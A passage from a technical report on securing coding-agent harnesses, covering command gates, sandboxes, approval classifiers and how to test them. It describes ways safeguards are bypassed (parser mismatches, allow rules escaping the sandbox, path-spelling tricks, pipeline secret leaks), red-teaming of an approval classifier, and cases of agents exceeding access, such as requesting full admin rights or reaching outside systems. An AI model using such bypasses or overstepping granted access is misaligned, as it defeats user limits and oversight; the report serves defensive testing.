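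Li classes this as a defect and reported it to OpenAI, but it matches the meaning of "allow" in OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI recommends such rules when a task needs a specific exception, so that the user doesn't have to widen access for everything else. OpenAI's own staff have allow rules for viewing proposed changes on GitHub and for inspecting computing clusters (OpenAI, 2026).

That is a fair argument for a command that can do only one thing. But a Codex rule matches the beginning of a command, so the exception also covers any arguments that follow. The rule is also easy to misread. *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (2026), a guide for practitioners, has a diagram showing allowed commands running inside the sandbox. Someone who starts a session in read-only mode would probably expect the same.

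Suppose a gate wrongly allows 10% of harmful commands, and a sandbox independently fails to contain 1%. If allowed commands still run in the sandbox, 0.1% of harmful commands succeed. If the gate's approval also lets commands skip the sandbox, 10% succeed, and improving the sandbox makes no difference.

Approval should therefore never loosen confinement. An allow rule may save the user a prompt, but the command should still run within the limits the user chose for the session. Li states the same requirement for command gates. If a command needs more access, the user can widen one named limit for it, for example by allowing connections to a single address, and leave the others in force.

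The main objection is that strict limits can lead people to turn the sandbox off. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to Codex's Full Access mode, in which the environment enforces no rules. A sandbox with a few exceptions is safer than none, so anyone who adopts the stricter design first has to make the sandbox permissive enough for ordinary builds and tests. OpenAI's automatic reviewer doesn't follow the rule either, since its approval lets a command leave the sandbox. But it reviews each request individually, whereas an allow rule applies to commands that nobody has seen yet.

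Adding a better layer can also bypass an existing one. Li connected ShellPlan, the stricter gate, to Codex through a plug-in server, so the commands ran outside Codex's own sandbox, although under an account with few rights.

### Reasonable decisions that combine into a leak

In the Codex case, one check let through commands that it should have stopped. Harm can also occur when every check correctly tests what it was designed to test. Novee Security, which tests companies' defences by attacking them, found this in automated build pipelines that use Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. According to Novee (2026), one component marked as safe something that an attacker could influence, and another then used it with greater authority.

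Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes one such combination. A pipeline approves a command because it only reads data, and a later step posts the output on a public discussion page by default. Each decision is reasonable, but if the output contains a secret, the pipeline has published it. Elad Meged, who did the research, tested the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations and obtained secrets from Anthropic's.

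The findings fit a general pattern:

| Earlier decision | What a later stage does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| This command only reads | Publishes the command's output | A secret becomes public |
| This web address is approved | Trusts whatever the address serves | A stranger's content counts as safe |
| This stage may write to the shared folder | Loads a file from the folder as instructions | An attacker who influenced the first agent also steers the second |

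Miss rates don't reveal this kind of fault. A tester who measured the first check against its own rule, "approve commands that only read", would find no error. None of the checks covered whether a secret could reach the public. Testing against an effect policy that forbids sending secrets out would expose the gap, but only if the test covered the whole pipeline.

Fixing single checks tended to move the weak point. Meged reported several findings to Anthropic, which fixed each one, and says that every fix showed where the new boundary was and so where to look next. In the last round, Meged still recovered secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed. Meged doesn't think the fixes were careless, but argues that paying a bounty for each bypass encourages a vendor to treat each one as an isolated bug.

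The other two vendors made broader changes. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google changed how Gemini CLI grants trust when it runs unattended. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented that the agent's instruction file is an untrusted input. Novee has a commercial interest in showing that vendors' own checks are insufficient, but Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, so the vendors evidently took the findings seriously.

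A fix that causes some new misses can still be worthwhile. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

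For faults that arise from how components are combined, Meged recommends that each component check trust again when it uses something, instead of relying on an earlier label. A team can start by listing everything the agent produces or can change, then tracing each item to any later stage that has different privileges. At each handover, the team should check whether the later stage publishes the item, loads it as configuration or passes it to a more powerful tool.

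### Where to put the weight

Researchers and vendors agree that an agent needs several layers, but they disagree about which one has to hold when the others fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that it should be the code outside the model. The paper treats the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, which isn't trusted even if it behaves well. The security argument should hold for any model, whether a bad action comes from an attacker, an error or the model's own aims. The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the code that checks its actions, so every interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile use.

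One advantage of explicit rules is that restrictions accumulate. If the enforcement code is correct and doesn't change, a narrower policy still blocks everything the old one blocked. A classifier doesn't guarantee this, as the 2% in Apollo's second test shows.

The paper concedes that training helps, and that system-level controls take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness. Nobody has a reliable way to turn a request in ordinary language into a formal policy, so a system may perfectly enforce a policy that doesn't match what the user wanted.

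OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a combination of training, model-based checks and sandboxing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that several layers reduce the dependence on any single safeguard, and that the balance between them should change as a model moves towards release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once people are using the model for practical work, the model needs broader access, and alignment matters more.

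The best argument for this position is that a sandbox can't detect many harmful actions. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier caught the mismatch between the request and the role. A sandbox that permitted connections to the cloud service would have allowed either level of access.

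OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The Codex sandbox does not prevent all harm either. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters an installed tool, which the developer's editor later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic accepts that some risk remains in auto mode because the mode depends on classifiers.

The incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems supports both positions. OpenAI concludes that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, and it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to incomplete containment, since the shared package service that relayed the agents' requests also let separately sandboxed runs communicate. This second explanation identifies what went wrong, but the paper also says that complete containment is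 difficult to build and validate, especially around large shared services, so a team needs some way to notice when it fails.

The systems position is stronger for effects that code can recognise, such as a write outside the workspace, because no text can change how a fixed rule applies. When the harm depends on what the user meant, a model or a person has to judge, and fixed rules can only limit the damage from a wrong judgement.

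### Finding shared causes of failure

Defence in depth assumes that the layers fail for different reasons, and even a small shared cause can undo much of the benefit. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful actions get past both. Now suppose one percentage point of each layer's misses comes from a fault they share, and the rest are independent. The joint miss rate rises to about 1.2%, nearly five times as high. Improving either layer can't bring the joint rate below 1% while the shared fault remains.

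A team can look for such causes in five steps:

1. Choose one forbidden effect and list the layers that should prevent it.
2. For each layer, write down its parser, model, settings file and author, along with anything that can switch the layer off.
3. Count layers that share an entry as a single layer until a test shows that they fail separately.
4. In a disposable copy of the system, break the shared part, for example by removing the settings file, and see which layers still prevent the effect.
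5. Run the same harmful cases through each layer separately, count the cases that all of them miss, and compare this with the product of their miss rates.

The four entries in the second step lead to different repairs:

| Shared cause | Example | Way to separate the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | One parser fault in Mistral Vibe hid a command from the deny list, the 15 program-specific checks and the path check | Add a sandbox, which doesn't parse commands |
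| Model | In auto mode's original design, one model made both the quick decision and the careful one | Use another model, or give the second check different evidence |
| Settings file | A fault in Claude Code discarded certain file rules for the built-in tools and the sandbox alike | Set the most important limits separately in each layer |
| Author | A team copies a vendor's default configuration, including its mistaken assumptions | Have someone else write the test cases |

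The parser fault that Li found also affected Gemini CLI. Two products can therefore share a cause of failure, so running a second agent as a cross-check may add less than it appears to.

Shared authorship is the easiest cause to overlook because it leaves no trace in the running software. The vulnerable build configurations that recur across public repositories may be an example. If one person on a team writes both the prompt and the matching deny rule, the two stay consistent, but any misunderstanding will affect both. A second person who writes tests from the effect policy, without looking at the rules, is more likely to find the misunderstanding.

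The fifth step needs many cases, because the overlap can be measured only on actions that one layer misses. Anthropic's experiment used more than 1,000 commands and produced 116 classifier misses. A team that tries 50 commands against an equally good classifier can expect five or six misses, too few to distinguish independent layers from layers that nearly always fail together.

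## Testing for inconsistent enforcement before release

Developers usually test a rule on the route they had in mind when they wrote it. A rule against reading saved keys may therefore pass its tests in the file-reading tool and fail in the embedded browser. To find such gaps before release, a team has to try to produce each effect its policy forbids by every route, in every mode and on every platform the product supports.

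### Running one attempt

Each attempt covers one combination of effect, route, mode and platform:

1. Start a disposable machine from a saved image. Put marker files and worthless keys on it, and connect it to a server that stands in for the internet and records whatever arrives.
2. Record the state of the files and start logging every program that runs.
3. Send the harness a prepared tool call that would cause the forbidden effect. For a hook or start-up code, trigger the event that starts it.
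4. Stop the agent and compare the machine and the server's log with the earlier record.
5. Note separately whether the product reported that it allowed the action, refused it or asked for approval.
6. Delete the machine.

The third step replaces the model with a script, because a real model might decline the action, which would hide a gap in the harness. Li used fixed responses this way with four products to distinguish permissive default settings from faulty checks. Later runs with real models can test whether a gap has practical consequences.

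The comparison in the fourth step decides the result. If the effect occurred, the test fails, even if the product logged a refusal. If nothing changed and the log shows a refusal by the expected rule, the test passes. If nothing changed and the log shows no refusal, the result is unknown, because the attempt may never have reached the check.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judged attacks on six coding agents by changes to files and databases, recorded events and the data that a receiving server collected. It kept these checks outside the agent's workspace. The paper warns that an agent can refuse in words and still make the forbidden call.

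Problems with the test setup can also distort the results. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, recorded an escape that looked like a fault in the command gate under test. An earlier run had deleted some planted files, and Jing had recreated them without restoring the whole disk image. After a full restore, the escape and two other apparent errors disappeared. In another run, a test script emptied the log and destroyed the 47 results recorded so far, so the log has to be somewhere the agent can't write. Jing's comparison of files before and after also failed to attribute a change in 3 of 117 runs, because the action had created a new file during the run.

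### Controls with known answers

Each batch needs some harmless actions that the product must allow and some plainly forbidden ones that it must refuse. A successful edit in the workspace shows that the tool works, and the refusal of a command that a deny rule names exactly shows that the rules have loaded. Li ran 28 such controls, 10 harmless and 18 forbidden, with each of two models. All 56 gave the expected result, so a gate accidentally switched off can't explain the failures Li found.

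As Jing points out, a layer that rejects everything would pass a test suite containing only bad inputs. Zhu and colleagues found a real case. When they marked a project folder as untrusted, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 runs. Successful attack checks fell from 73.3% to zero, but Gemini CLI also completed none of the work.

Running the same attack with a protection on and off shows whether the protection has any effect. Zhu and colleagues did this for settings that restrict which paths an agent may access. In Codex, all 40 attack checks succeeded without the restriction and none succeeded with it. In Claude Code, 39 of 40 succeeded whether the setting was on or off. The attacks used helper scripts, and Claude Code's path rules don't cover what a script does, which may explain the difference. A test that only confirmed the setting was on would have missed the failure in Claude Code.

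### Choosing among 288 combinations

Suppose a vendor wants to test these combinations:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| 8 routes | Shell tool, file editor, file search, web fetch, embedded browser, plug-in server, sub-agent, hook |
| 12 forbidden effects | Outside the workspace: read a key; create, change or delete a file. Inside it: change Git's records, the agent's settings or the instruction file. Elsewhere: start an unlisted program; leave a program running after the session; contact an unlisted address; send data in a domain name lookup; change an outside service |
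| 3 modes | Plan mode, ordinary mode, headless run |

There are 8 × 12 × 3 = 288 cells. Some look impossible, such as deleting a file with the search tool, but it takes little effort to confirm that with one attempt.

Pairwise selection reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. There are 96 pairs of a route and an effect, so the minimum is 96 tests, which is enough if the modes rotate. One way to rotate them is to number the routes and effects, then choose the mode for each pair by the remainder when the sum of its two numbers is divided by 3. Every route and every effect then appears in all three modes.

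Pairwise selection works because most software failures depend on only a few values. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that about 40% of the failures in one web server depended on a single value, and another 30% on two values together. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all failures involve six or fewer values, and warns that testing pairs alone isn't enough.

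Pairwise selection can miss serious failures in a coding agent. If a rule fails only for one combination of effect, route and mode, the 96 tests have a one-in-three chance of including it. One layer can also hide a fault in another. Plan mode should block every change to a file, so trying to change Git's records in plan mode doesn't show whether the rule that protects those records works. Rotation would test 32 of the 96 route-effect pairs only in plan mode.

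A team can avoid this by testing all 96 pairs in ordinary mode, where fewer other restrictions apply. Twelve tests in each of the two remaining modes are enough to cover every route and effect there.

| Selection | Tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise with rotating modes | 96 | Faults that need three particular values; faults that plan mode hides |
| All route-effect pairs in ordinary mode, plus 12 tests in each other mode | 120 | Faults that occur only in plan mode or a headless run, for one route and effect |
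| Every cell | 288 | Faults that depend on something outside the table |

With three operating systems, the full table grows to 864 cells. A similar rotation can still cover every pair of values in 96 tests. Spreading the 288 tests evenly over the three systems covers every combination of three values, but not every combination of four. Scripted attempts take little effort, so a sensible routine is to run 120 tests after each change and all 288 before a release.

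### ParseGap as a differential test

These tests use one example of each effect per cell. A command gate needs many more examples, because countless commands can cause the same effect. Nobody can write down the correct verdict for every command, so Li's ParseGap runs each product's unmodified gate on a command and compares its decision with the effects Li recorded when Bash ran the same command.

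The formal definition has three parts. For a command *s* on a machine in state σ:

- Eff(*s*, σ) is the set of effects when Bash runs *s* without a sandbox.
- *s* is active if Eff(*s*, σ) contains at least one effect that the policy forbids.
- The gate commits a violation if *s* is active and the gate's decision on it is "allow".

A violation is therefore a false allow. A decision to ask the user doesn't count as one, even if a tired user would have approved the command. Requiring *s* to be active excludes commands that look dangerous but do nothing, perhaps because they contain a mistake. Of 4,546 attack commands in Li's six test sets, 372 had no forbidden effect, and counting them would have distorted the results.

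Li identified three places where checking and execution diverge across the eight products. Two are the allow-list faults described earlier, in which the gate and Bash parse a command differently or a permitted program does something its name doesn't suggest. The third is confinement, where an approved command does something the user's chosen sandbox would have prevented, as with the Codex allow rule.

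Li merged failures that came from the same decision in the code, leaving 17 root causes. Some of them fall outside the three places:

| Fault | Root causes |
|---|---|
| The gate and the shell parse the command differently | 7 |
| A permitted program's arguments, variables or redirected output cause the effect | 5 |
| Headless mode allows commands by default | 2 |
| A user's allow rule overrides a required approval | 1 |
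| An allow rule switches off the sandbox | 1 |
| The product's check for dangerous commands misses the effect | 1 |

A good result on one test set did not predict a good result on another. The next table compares two of Li's attack sets with harmless commands that each gate unnecessarily referred for approval:

| Product | Unusual syntax allowed (405 cases) | Harmful arguments allowed (55 cases) | Harmless commands referred (161 cases) |
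|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 41 | 2.5% |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 47 | 1.9% |
| Cline | 44.0% | 44 | 0% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 41 | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 41 | 2.5% |
| Continue | 3.7% | 9 | 11.2% |
| Codex | 3.0% | 39 | 23.0% |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 20 | 17.4% |

Codex's gate approved 39 of the 55 argument cases, but a vendor that tested only syntax would have thought it nearly sound. Cline's figure for harmless commands isn't comparable with the others because it comes from a different check that Li could not match to the common policy.

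To find out whether these gaps matter in practice, Li had two models drive the unmodified products. In seven of the eight, Li had configured rules or a read-only mode that should have prevented the effect. Those trials ended as follows:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden effect occurred | 32 | 24 |
| The model made no shell call | 0 | 6 |
| The model changed the command, and the product required approval | 0 | 2 |
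| A rule blocked the command | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 33 |

In six of DeepSeek's nine safe runs, the model didn't try to produce the effect, so those runs don't show that the products' controls worked. Li reports another 13 trials per model separately because those trials used modes that permit the effect by default.

Li's prompts asked directly for the test commands, so these trials show that the effects can occur, but not how often they would in ordinary use. In a smaller set of trials, the instructions were in a project's README file instead. OpenCode then produced the forbidden effect in four of four trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and two of four with DeepSeek. Roo Code produced it in five of five trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and one of five with DeepSeek.

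Li's tests covered only Linux, Bash and products whose terms allow such testing. The container had no network, and the policy did not cover reading confidential files, so the tests could not detect a leak. Outside the workspace, the file comparison covered only a few chosen locations. Li also wrote the allow rules, and a user with fewer or narrower rules would have fewer of the gaps.

A test of the gate also misses any action that doesn't pass through it. While installing a different gate in Codex, Li found that Codex could, as it started up, run a program specified by an untrusted project, outside the sandbox and before the model's first turn. A test would find this only if it covered start-up as a route for running programs.

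Li reported the new faults to the vendors and the parser's maintainers on 22 November 2026 and gave them 90 days, until about 20 February 2027, to fix them before publishing the details. The makers of Roo Code and Continue had already archived those projects, so their users may never get a fix.

### Tests that need no reference answer

Metamorphic testing checks whether two results are consistent with each other, so unlike ParseGap, it needs neither a policy nor a machine on which to run each command. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains the method, which three researchers proposed in 1998. The tester needs to know how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way, but not what the correct output is. One such relation can check any number of automatically generated inputs.

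For a command gate, the decisions can be ranked by strictness as allow < ask < deny. If *d*(*c*) is the decision on command *c*, and *h* is a step that changes nothing, then

*d*(*h* followed by *c*) ≥ *d*(*c*).

Adding a harmless step to a command may make the gate more cautious, but it must not make the gate allow something it would have refused. Claude Code broke this rule until a fix in April 2026. According to Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, when a command had too many parts, the public builds stopped comparing them with the user's deny rules and showed a general approval prompt instead. Anthropic had introduced the limit because checking very long commands froze the interface. A test generator that kept adding harmless steps to a forbidden command would have found the fault even if no one suspected a limit.

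Another relation is that if paths *p* and *q* lead to the same file, the gate must make the same decision about both. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes a violation in Claude Code before version 2.1.7, where a deny rule protected a file under its own name but not through a symbolic link. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) describes another in Cursor, whose protection for sensitive files was case-sensitive even on case-insensitive file systems, so a protected path written with different capitalization got through.

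The same idea works across routes. The gate that Jing studied accepts both command text and structured requests. A test that sent one action through both got opposite decisions, because two components assigned different roles to one field. A collection of 313 older cases had not revealed the mismatch. Jing also tests that similar-looking commands with different effects get different decisions, because a gate that made the same decision about everything would pass every consistency test.

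Each relation holds only under certain conditions. A step that changes the current folder isn't harmless, because the next command may then refer to a different file. Two spellings that refer to the same file on Windows may refer to different files on Linux. Jing found a similar difference with environment variables, whose names are case-sensitive on Linux but not on Windows. A rule that protected one path on Windows protected something else after it was faithfully translated to Linux.

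Violations are easier to interpret for a gate than for a language model. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three models, checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that about 62% of those were real errors. Many of the rest arose because two differently worded answers can both be right. A gate gives one of three answers, so a program can compare its answers exactly.

To test a whole agent, a team has to compare the final states of the machine. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats two task descriptions as equivalent if they should lead to the same end state, whatever steps the agent takes. A team could word one request in several ways and check that the agent never causes the forbidden effect. A model's results vary between runs, so the team should compare failure rates over many runs.

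Consistency tests can't find a mistake that is the same everywhere. If a gate wrongly permits a file under every spelling of its path, the test passes. Differential testing finds that kind of fault because it compares the gate's decision with what the machine did.

### Testing the tests

A test suite may pass because the product is sound or because the suite is weak. To tell these apart, Jing broke a copy of the gate in 50 ways, one at a time, and reran the tests, which caught 46 of the faults. Three of the four missed faults revealed gaps in the tests. For example, no test had used a declared path that ran through a symbolic link. The result for the fourth depended on which files were on the test machine, and deleting one planted file changed it.

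An earlier version of the suite compared only the gate's decisions, so it missed six changes to the gate's stated reasons. Comparing the reasons as well caught five of the six. Reasons matter because when the wrong rule causes a refusal, a later edit to that rule can remove the refusal.

A team could disconnect the check from one of the coding agent's routes at a time and confirm that the test suite fails each time. If the suite still passes with the path check disconnected from the file search tool, for example, it has no working test of that route.

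### How much a clean result proves

One false allow proves that a gap exists. A run without any proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose a check fails on a share *p* of all cases. The chance that *n* independent random cases all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the *p* for which that chance equals 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

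The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Independent cases, no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Independent test cases are hard to get. A gate built from fixed rules gives the same answer each time, so running one command 100 times still counts as one case. With a model, repeated runs do provide information, but only about that case. In one of Li's experiments, ten models each attempted nine attack tasks against ShellPlan, the gate Li built, and none of the 90 runs succeeded. If the 90 runs are independent, the true success rate could be up to about 3%. If runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so that each task counts only once, the rate could be up to 28%.

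The bound also applies only to the kind of case the tester sampled. Codex's read-only sandbox had a clean run on the 55 argument cases, but Li chose those cases from programs' manuals, not at random from everything an agent might run, so the 5.3% in the table is not an estimate of how often the sandbox fails in use. A clean run through the 288 cells covers only one form of each effect. To say more about a cell, the team has to generate many forms of the effect at random and report how it generated them.

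Attackers deliberately search for the cases that the tests left out, rather than sampling at random. Rehberger did so within weeks of auto mode's clean result in 720 attempts.

### Attacks that the developer has not seen

A test stops being a fair sample once the developer has used it to improve the product. The developer can fix the test cases one by one and reach a perfect score without reducing the failure rate on other cases.

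Apollo Research's two-week trial with auto mode shows how to avoid this. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, in three sets that covered general failures, data theft and threats to safety. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a collection of attacks that had got past the approval classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo held back a separate set of attacks for the retest.

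The retest result given earlier comes only from the unseen attacks. About half of the attacks missed before were now caught, and about 2% of the others were newly missed, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks that Anthropic had worked on. The fall in the overall miss rate from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence of this, because Anthropic calculated it over the shared and unseen attacks together. The rate for the unseen attacks alone may still be similar. If the original had missed 12% of them too, the miss rate after the change would be about 8% (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%).

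Neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier. But without the unseen set, the 2% of newly missed attacks could easily have gone unnoticed, because retesting only the old failures doesn't show what a fix has broken.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists questions that the trial raised, such as whether a monitor should act when the agent introduces a risky change or only when someone runs or publishes it. The answer affects the score, because a later block counts as a miss if the test requires an early one. The tester and the developer have to settle these questions before the test begins.

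A team can apply the same method on a small scale. Before repairs begin, one person reserves some of the cases. All variants of one fault should go into the same group, because a variant left in the developers' group would reveal the answer. Once the developers have seen a reserved case fail, the team needs a new case to replace it.

### Release criteria

A release should wait if any of these is true:

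- The tests ran on a different build or configuration from the one that customers will get.
- A forbidden effect occurred, or a cell has no confirmed attempt.
- A control gave the wrong answer.
- The team fixed a fault on one route but has not searched for it on the others.
- The product blocks more harmless work than the team agreed to accept beforehand.

Tests have to run on the package that customers install, with its default settings. When Claude Code had its long-command fault, tests of the newer parser that Adversa AI found in the codebase would have passed even though customers were still running the old one.

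The suite also has to run again after every patch, including patches unrelated to security. The limit on long commands, for example, began as a performance fix. Changes to the model, the prompt or the classifier can also alter results. Apollo Research expects new versions of a monitor to trigger further rounds of testing, even without a new model release.

After a repair, the next step is to check everywhere else the same assumption occurs. Cursor fixed its problem with capital letters in version 1.7, but NVD's *CVE-2025-64108* records that in versions up to 1.7.44, other peculiarities of Windows paths still let an injected instruction get around the protection for sensitive files. The first fix had dealt with only one way to spell a path differently. Testing whether every spelling of a path gets the same decision might have found the others.

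Vendors can also test their own products against security advisories about other companies' products, starting the day each advisory appears. Li ran 33 working examples from published advisories against the eight gates. Every gate approved at least 2 of them, and those of Cline and Qwen Code approved 21.

Blocked work belongs in the same results, because users who can't do their jobs switch protections off. Zhu and colleagues measured both sides for each setting they tested, across 2,500 runs with the model GLM-5.2:

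| Setting switched on | Successful attack checks, off and on | Passed task checks, off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1%, 0.8% | 90.9%, 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3%, 0.8% | 69.8%, 35.8% |
| Command allow list | 98.1%, 50.0% | 99.2%, 97.7% |
| Command deny list | 41.7%, 1.3% | 94.6%, 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 95.0%, 46.9% | 81.6%, 81.9% |

Nearly all the losses in the first two rows came from tasks that needed the network or had to change files. The developer had chosen the wrong setting for those tasks, so the losses don't mean that the settings are faulty. The deny list appears to be the best choice against these attacks, which were fixed in advance, but a real attacker could pick commands that the list omits. The attack checks also aren't independent, because one run could contain several of them.

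A high rate of blocked work sometimes has a simple cause, such as boilerplate in the scripts being checked. When Jing set the system to block every case where the gate's verdict was uncertain, it blocked all eight harmless scripts in the test and prevented no additional harm. The uncertainty came from comment lines and other standard text around the commands, not from the commands themselves. After Jing removed that text before the check, the same strict policy blocked none of the eight and still stopped all 57 harmful scripts.

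## Checking the enforcement code by analysis and proof

Even the full set of 288 tests leaves most paths through the code untried, because the code behind a single cell may branch many times. A function with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^20 paths, about a million, and the missing check may be on any of them. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can follow every call from every route, including routes that nobody thought to test. But it works from a simplified version of the program, which may include paths that never occur, causing false alarms, or leave out real ones, hiding faults.

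### Searching for missing checks

A search of this kind takes five steps:

1. List the sensitive operations, such as writing a file, starting a program or opening a network connection.
2. Build a call graph, which is a map of the functions that each function can call.
3. Trace back from each operation to every entry point, meaning every place where model output or an outside event enters the harness.
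4. Record the checks that lie on every path between the two.
5. Report any operation that two entry points reach with different checks.

Let *C*(*e*, *o*) be the set of checks that every code path from entry point *e* to operation *o* must pass. The search reports *e*₁ and *e*₂ if both reach *o* but *C*(*e*₁, *o*) ≠ *C*(*e*₂, *o*). For example, the file editor might have to pass a file-path check and the user's deny rules before it opens a file, while the code that loads skills passes only the file-path check. Nobody has to write down the correct policy first, because the search compares the entry points with each other.

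*Kratos* (Shao, Ott and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to Android, where apps reach features such as Wi-Fi and phone calls through system services. The versions it studied had between 1,010 and 2,463 service functions that an app could call. The Kratos tool started from those functions, recorded the permission and identity checks along each path, and compared pairs of functions whose paths met. In Android 4.4, for example, two functions could change the Wi-Fi settings. One required a permission that only the system can hold, but the other gave the app a channel to the same underlying code and required only permissions that ordinary apps can get.

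Many paths meet in harmless utility functions, so Kratos discarded any shared function that also runs inside apps. It also discarded pairs with opposite purposes, such as reading a setting and changing it. People then checked the remaining reports by hand:

| Android version | Reports | Real inconsistencies | False alarms | Exploitable by an app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 21 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| 5.0 | 61 | 50 | 11 | 11 |
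| 5.1 | 63 | 49 | 14 | 10 |
| M preview | 73 | 58 | 15 | 8 |
| HTC One | 29 | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 3 | 128 | 102 | 26 | 10 |

About 79% of the reported inconsistencies were real, and each version took between 10 and 28 minutes to analyse. Many inconsistencies recur from one version to the next, so the last column contains only 14 distinct vulnerabilities. One let an app end phone calls without any permission. Eleven involved functions that Android hides from app developers but doesn't block. Most of the other inconsistencies were harmless in practice, often because each path required a permission that no ordinary app can hold. Google's engineers were sometimes unsure of the policy, and one left the comment "Do we need a permissions check here?" in the code.

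False alarms arose mainly when two functions shared code but differed in power. For example, deleting all of an app's records reasonably needs a stricter check than deleting one, but Kratos could not detect that difference. It also missed faults because it did not analyse C or C++ code or follow calls that the system makes indirectly. Shao and colleagues found by hand that an app could read the phone's network hardware address through a service with one permission, through a command-line program with another, or from a system file with none. A coding agent has the same problem when its file tool checks a path and its shell doesn't. Kratos's method also cannot detect a check that is missing from every route to a resource, because there is no inconsistency to report.

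### What static search finds in an agent

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, searched the code of OpenClaw, the open-source agent with many advisories, using two common analysis tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. They added rules for faults typical of agents, such as a file operation with no path check. They derived these rules from 229 advisories published before April 2026, then tested them once on 217 later ones.

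| Tool | Later advisories found with standard rules | With the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The gain was largest for faults with a recognisable form. Standard Semgrep rules found none of the 15 advisories about symbolic links, and the added rules found 13. Incomplete deny lists were much harder to detect. Semgrep found 37.5% of them and CodeQL found 50%, because a list with a missing entry looks the same as a complete one.

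These detection rates are probably too high. An advisory counted as found if the tool reported anything in a file that the repair later changed, so an unrelated warning could count. When Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 reports by hand, only 6 were real faults. At that rate, a reviewer has to read about eight reports to find one fault, compared with fewer than two for Kratos.

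*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) lists connections in agents that a call graph can miss, including plug-ins, remote MCP servers and tools that the program registers while running. Comparing similar routes may reduce false alarms. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) describes FLINT, a tool for web applications that infers the expected check from neighbouring code but relies on that inference only after a separate step has verified it.

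### One enforcement point for every tool

The search becomes much simpler if every tool has to call a single function in the harness that decides every action, as in a reference monitor. The analysis then only has to establish that no path reaches the operating system without passing through that function, rather than compare the checks on many paths. A team can make this easy to verify by allowing only one module to write files, start programs or open connections, and making the build fail if any other module contains code that does. The policy has to be data that the function reads, not text in the prompt, because a call graph can't show whether a model will follow written instructions.

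The map of the harness doesn't cover other programs. A hook or plug-in server can write files without calling the harness again, so it needs its own sandbox or has to be turned off. For this reason, Li disabled Codex's built-in shell, sub-agents, hooks and plug-ins when routing its commands through ShellPlan, and stopped Codex from loading the project's settings. Li then traced 23 runs and found that every process the new command tool started matched either a logged request or one of ShellPlan's own preliminary checks. Any team can run the same comparison to look for routes that its analysis missed.

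*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a system that also puts policy in ordinary code but applies much of it before a session starts. Each agent definition belongs to one of five tiers, from read-only to unrestricted. The system refuses to install a read-only definition that lists a shell tool. It converts approved definitions into the formats of seven products and, in Claude Code and Cursor, adds hooks that compare commands with a list of forbidden patterns.

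In tests, the software caught all 10 altered files, all 15 definitions with too many tools and all 20 forbidden commands or paths. Madatha points out that these results show only that the checks recognise inputs written to trigger them. Like any deny list, the pattern list can miss anything it doesn't include. Coding agents also enforce the finished definitions unevenly, so a single policy file doesn't give the same protection in all of them. Claude Code enforces the list of permitted tools, Cursor checks mainly shell commands, and Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro enforce little or nothing from the definition while the agent runs.

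A keyed fingerprint protects the record of installed definitions, but by default any process running under the user's account can read the key and forge the fingerprint. These processes usually include the agent's shell commands. The design allows an organisation to use its own signing key instead, but the software doesn't support this yet.

### How Cedar's developers check their engine

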